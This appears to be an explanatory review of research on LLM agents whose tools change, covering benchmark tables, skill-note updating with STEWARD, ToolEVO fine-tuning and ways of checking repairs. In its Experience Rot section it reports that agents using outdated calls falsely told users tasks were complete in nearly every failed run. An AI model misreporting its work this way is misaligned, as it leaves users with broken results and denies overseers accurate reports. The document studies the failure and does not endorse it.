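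The best agent, GPT-5.5 running in OpenAI's Codex software, succeeded in 42.3% of the tasks, compared with 31.7% for GPT-5.5 in the benchmark's standard set-up. Search returned 90.4% of the tools on the most efficient route to the Codex agent, but only 19.9% of the tools it returned were on that route. In a separate test with DeepSeek-V3.2, removing irrelevant and outdated tools from the list raised the success rate, but adding the correct order of calls did not raise it further. The main difficulty was telling current tools from similar ones and using them correctly.

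Qiao and colleagues also tested agents that keep "skills", which are notes on how to do a task, based on earlier attempts. With the first version of the toolset, all four existing note-writing methods improved DeepSeek-V3.2's success rate. With the third and fifth versions, the agent using notes from one of these methods, AutoSkill, did worse than an agent with no notes.

They then compared three ways of treating the notes after the tools changed, starting from the same notes each time:

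| Treatment of the notes | DeepSeek-V3.2 success | Tokens per task | GPT-5.5 success | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them alone | 33.9% | 0 | 39.6% | 0 |
| Rewrite all of them | 34.6% | 1.27 million | 39.0% | 1.45 million |
| Update them selectively | 36.8% | 0.77 million | 40.8% | 1.01 million |

Selective updating did best and used 30% to 40% fewer tokens than a full rewrite. But with GPT-5.5, it used about a million tokens per task and improved results by only 1.2 percentage points over leaving the notes unchanged. The selective method is part of a system called STEWARD, which records which tools each note depends on. If a tool disappears, STEWARD deactivates the notes that depend on it but keeps them in case the tool comes back.

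### Old calls in the prompt

Outdated tool descriptions can harm an agent's performance whether or not it has had further training. In *Learning Evolving Tools for Large Language Models*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) changed tools on the server but left the old descriptions in the prompt. For example, "RetrieveAgenda" became "Fetch_Agenda_Data" and took different inputs. They compared models without further training, a model trained on examples of the old tools, and ToolEVO, which had practised with changing tools. The table shows accuracy on the easier questions.

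| Model | Tools unchanged | Tools changed | Changes unlike those in ToolEVO's training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, no further training | 57.4% | 52.4% | 43.1% |
| Llama 3 8B, no further training | 35.5% | 31.5% | 10.7% |
| Llama 3 8B, supervised fine-tuning | 70.2% | 37.2% | 20.4% |
| Llama 3 8B, ToolEVO | 66.7% | 66.2% | 61.6% |

Supervised fine-tuning doubled the small model's accuracy while the tools stayed the same, but most of that gain disappeared when the tools changed. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the model's extreme confidence in the usage given in the prompt. If they are right, the fine-tuned model was following outdated instructions too closely, and correcting the prompt might have restored much of its accuracy, though the experiment did not test this. ToolEVO used fine-tuning to teach the model to update tool descriptions itself, by reading error messages, trying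 the new call and writing the new usage into its own prompt.

ToolEVO depends on those error messages. *Experience Rot* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) studies changes that produce no error. In one test, an agent schedules a meeting and lists the participants in a field called "attendees". The calendar service then renames the field "guests", and the agent's current tool definition shows the new name. When asked to schedule another meeting, the agent still writes "attendees". The service accepts the call, ignores the unknown field and stores a meeting with no participants.

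Six models did such tasks with and without an earlier success in the conversation, and their weights stayed fixed. With complete documentation available, agents new to the task succeeded in 88% to 100% of cases, depending on the kind of change. Agents that had used the old version succeeded in 26% to 49%. In 347 of their 348 failed runs, they told the user the task was done.

These agents could still use the current tool. The same models nearly always used it correctly when the old call wasn't in view. The old call made checking seem unnecessary, and agents with experience searched the documentation before their first change in at most 6% of runs. Memory files, retrieved notes and saved skills caused the same failure.

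This seems to contradict the result from Liu and colleagues, in which memory helped GPT-5.4. The results may differ because Liu and colleagues tried to keep old calls working, so a remembered call was often still useful, whereas Xu and colleagues chose changes that made it wrong. An agent can't easily tell which kind of change it faces. In the tests by Xu and colleagues, announcing the update barely helped. Having the agent read back the stored result after each change worked, but it more than doubled the number of model calls.

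### Comparison with fine-tuning

Which approach is more accurate depends on the model and on whether the tools change. While the tools stayed the same, the fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama beat the 70-billion-parameter Llama without fine-tuning by 12.8 percentage points. When the tools changed but the prompt stayed the same, the fine-tuned model trailed by 15.2 points. On the fixed set of 50 web services, GPT-4 did well without fine-tuning, but the smallest Llama 2 needed it.

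The computation needed for updating text and for fine-tuning is harder to compare, because Qiao and colleagues measured the tokens used to update notes but did not fine-tune an agent on the same changes. Updating text can still take a lot of computation, since their updates used 0.77 and 1.01 million tokens per task. Longer descriptions also add tokens to every later request, which models fine-tuned to work without them avoid.

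A change to a description is easier to undo than fine-tuning, but restoring the old text does not undo changes to the tool itself. Restoring the old description would help with the train tickets, where the old call still worked, but would do harm with the calendar, where the service now needs the new field.

Ordinary test requests may also fail to show the developer that something has gone wrong. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Accepted but Wrong*, studied a similar problem in programs that need repair after an update to Python, Node.js or SQLite. They assembled possible repairs from a fixed set of code fragments. Checks on typical inputs accepted 41.0% of the wrong repairs. Adding one unusual input, based on the changes listed in the release notes, cut this to 6.5%. For the calendar, the equivalent check would be to schedule a meeting with participants and then look at the stored event.
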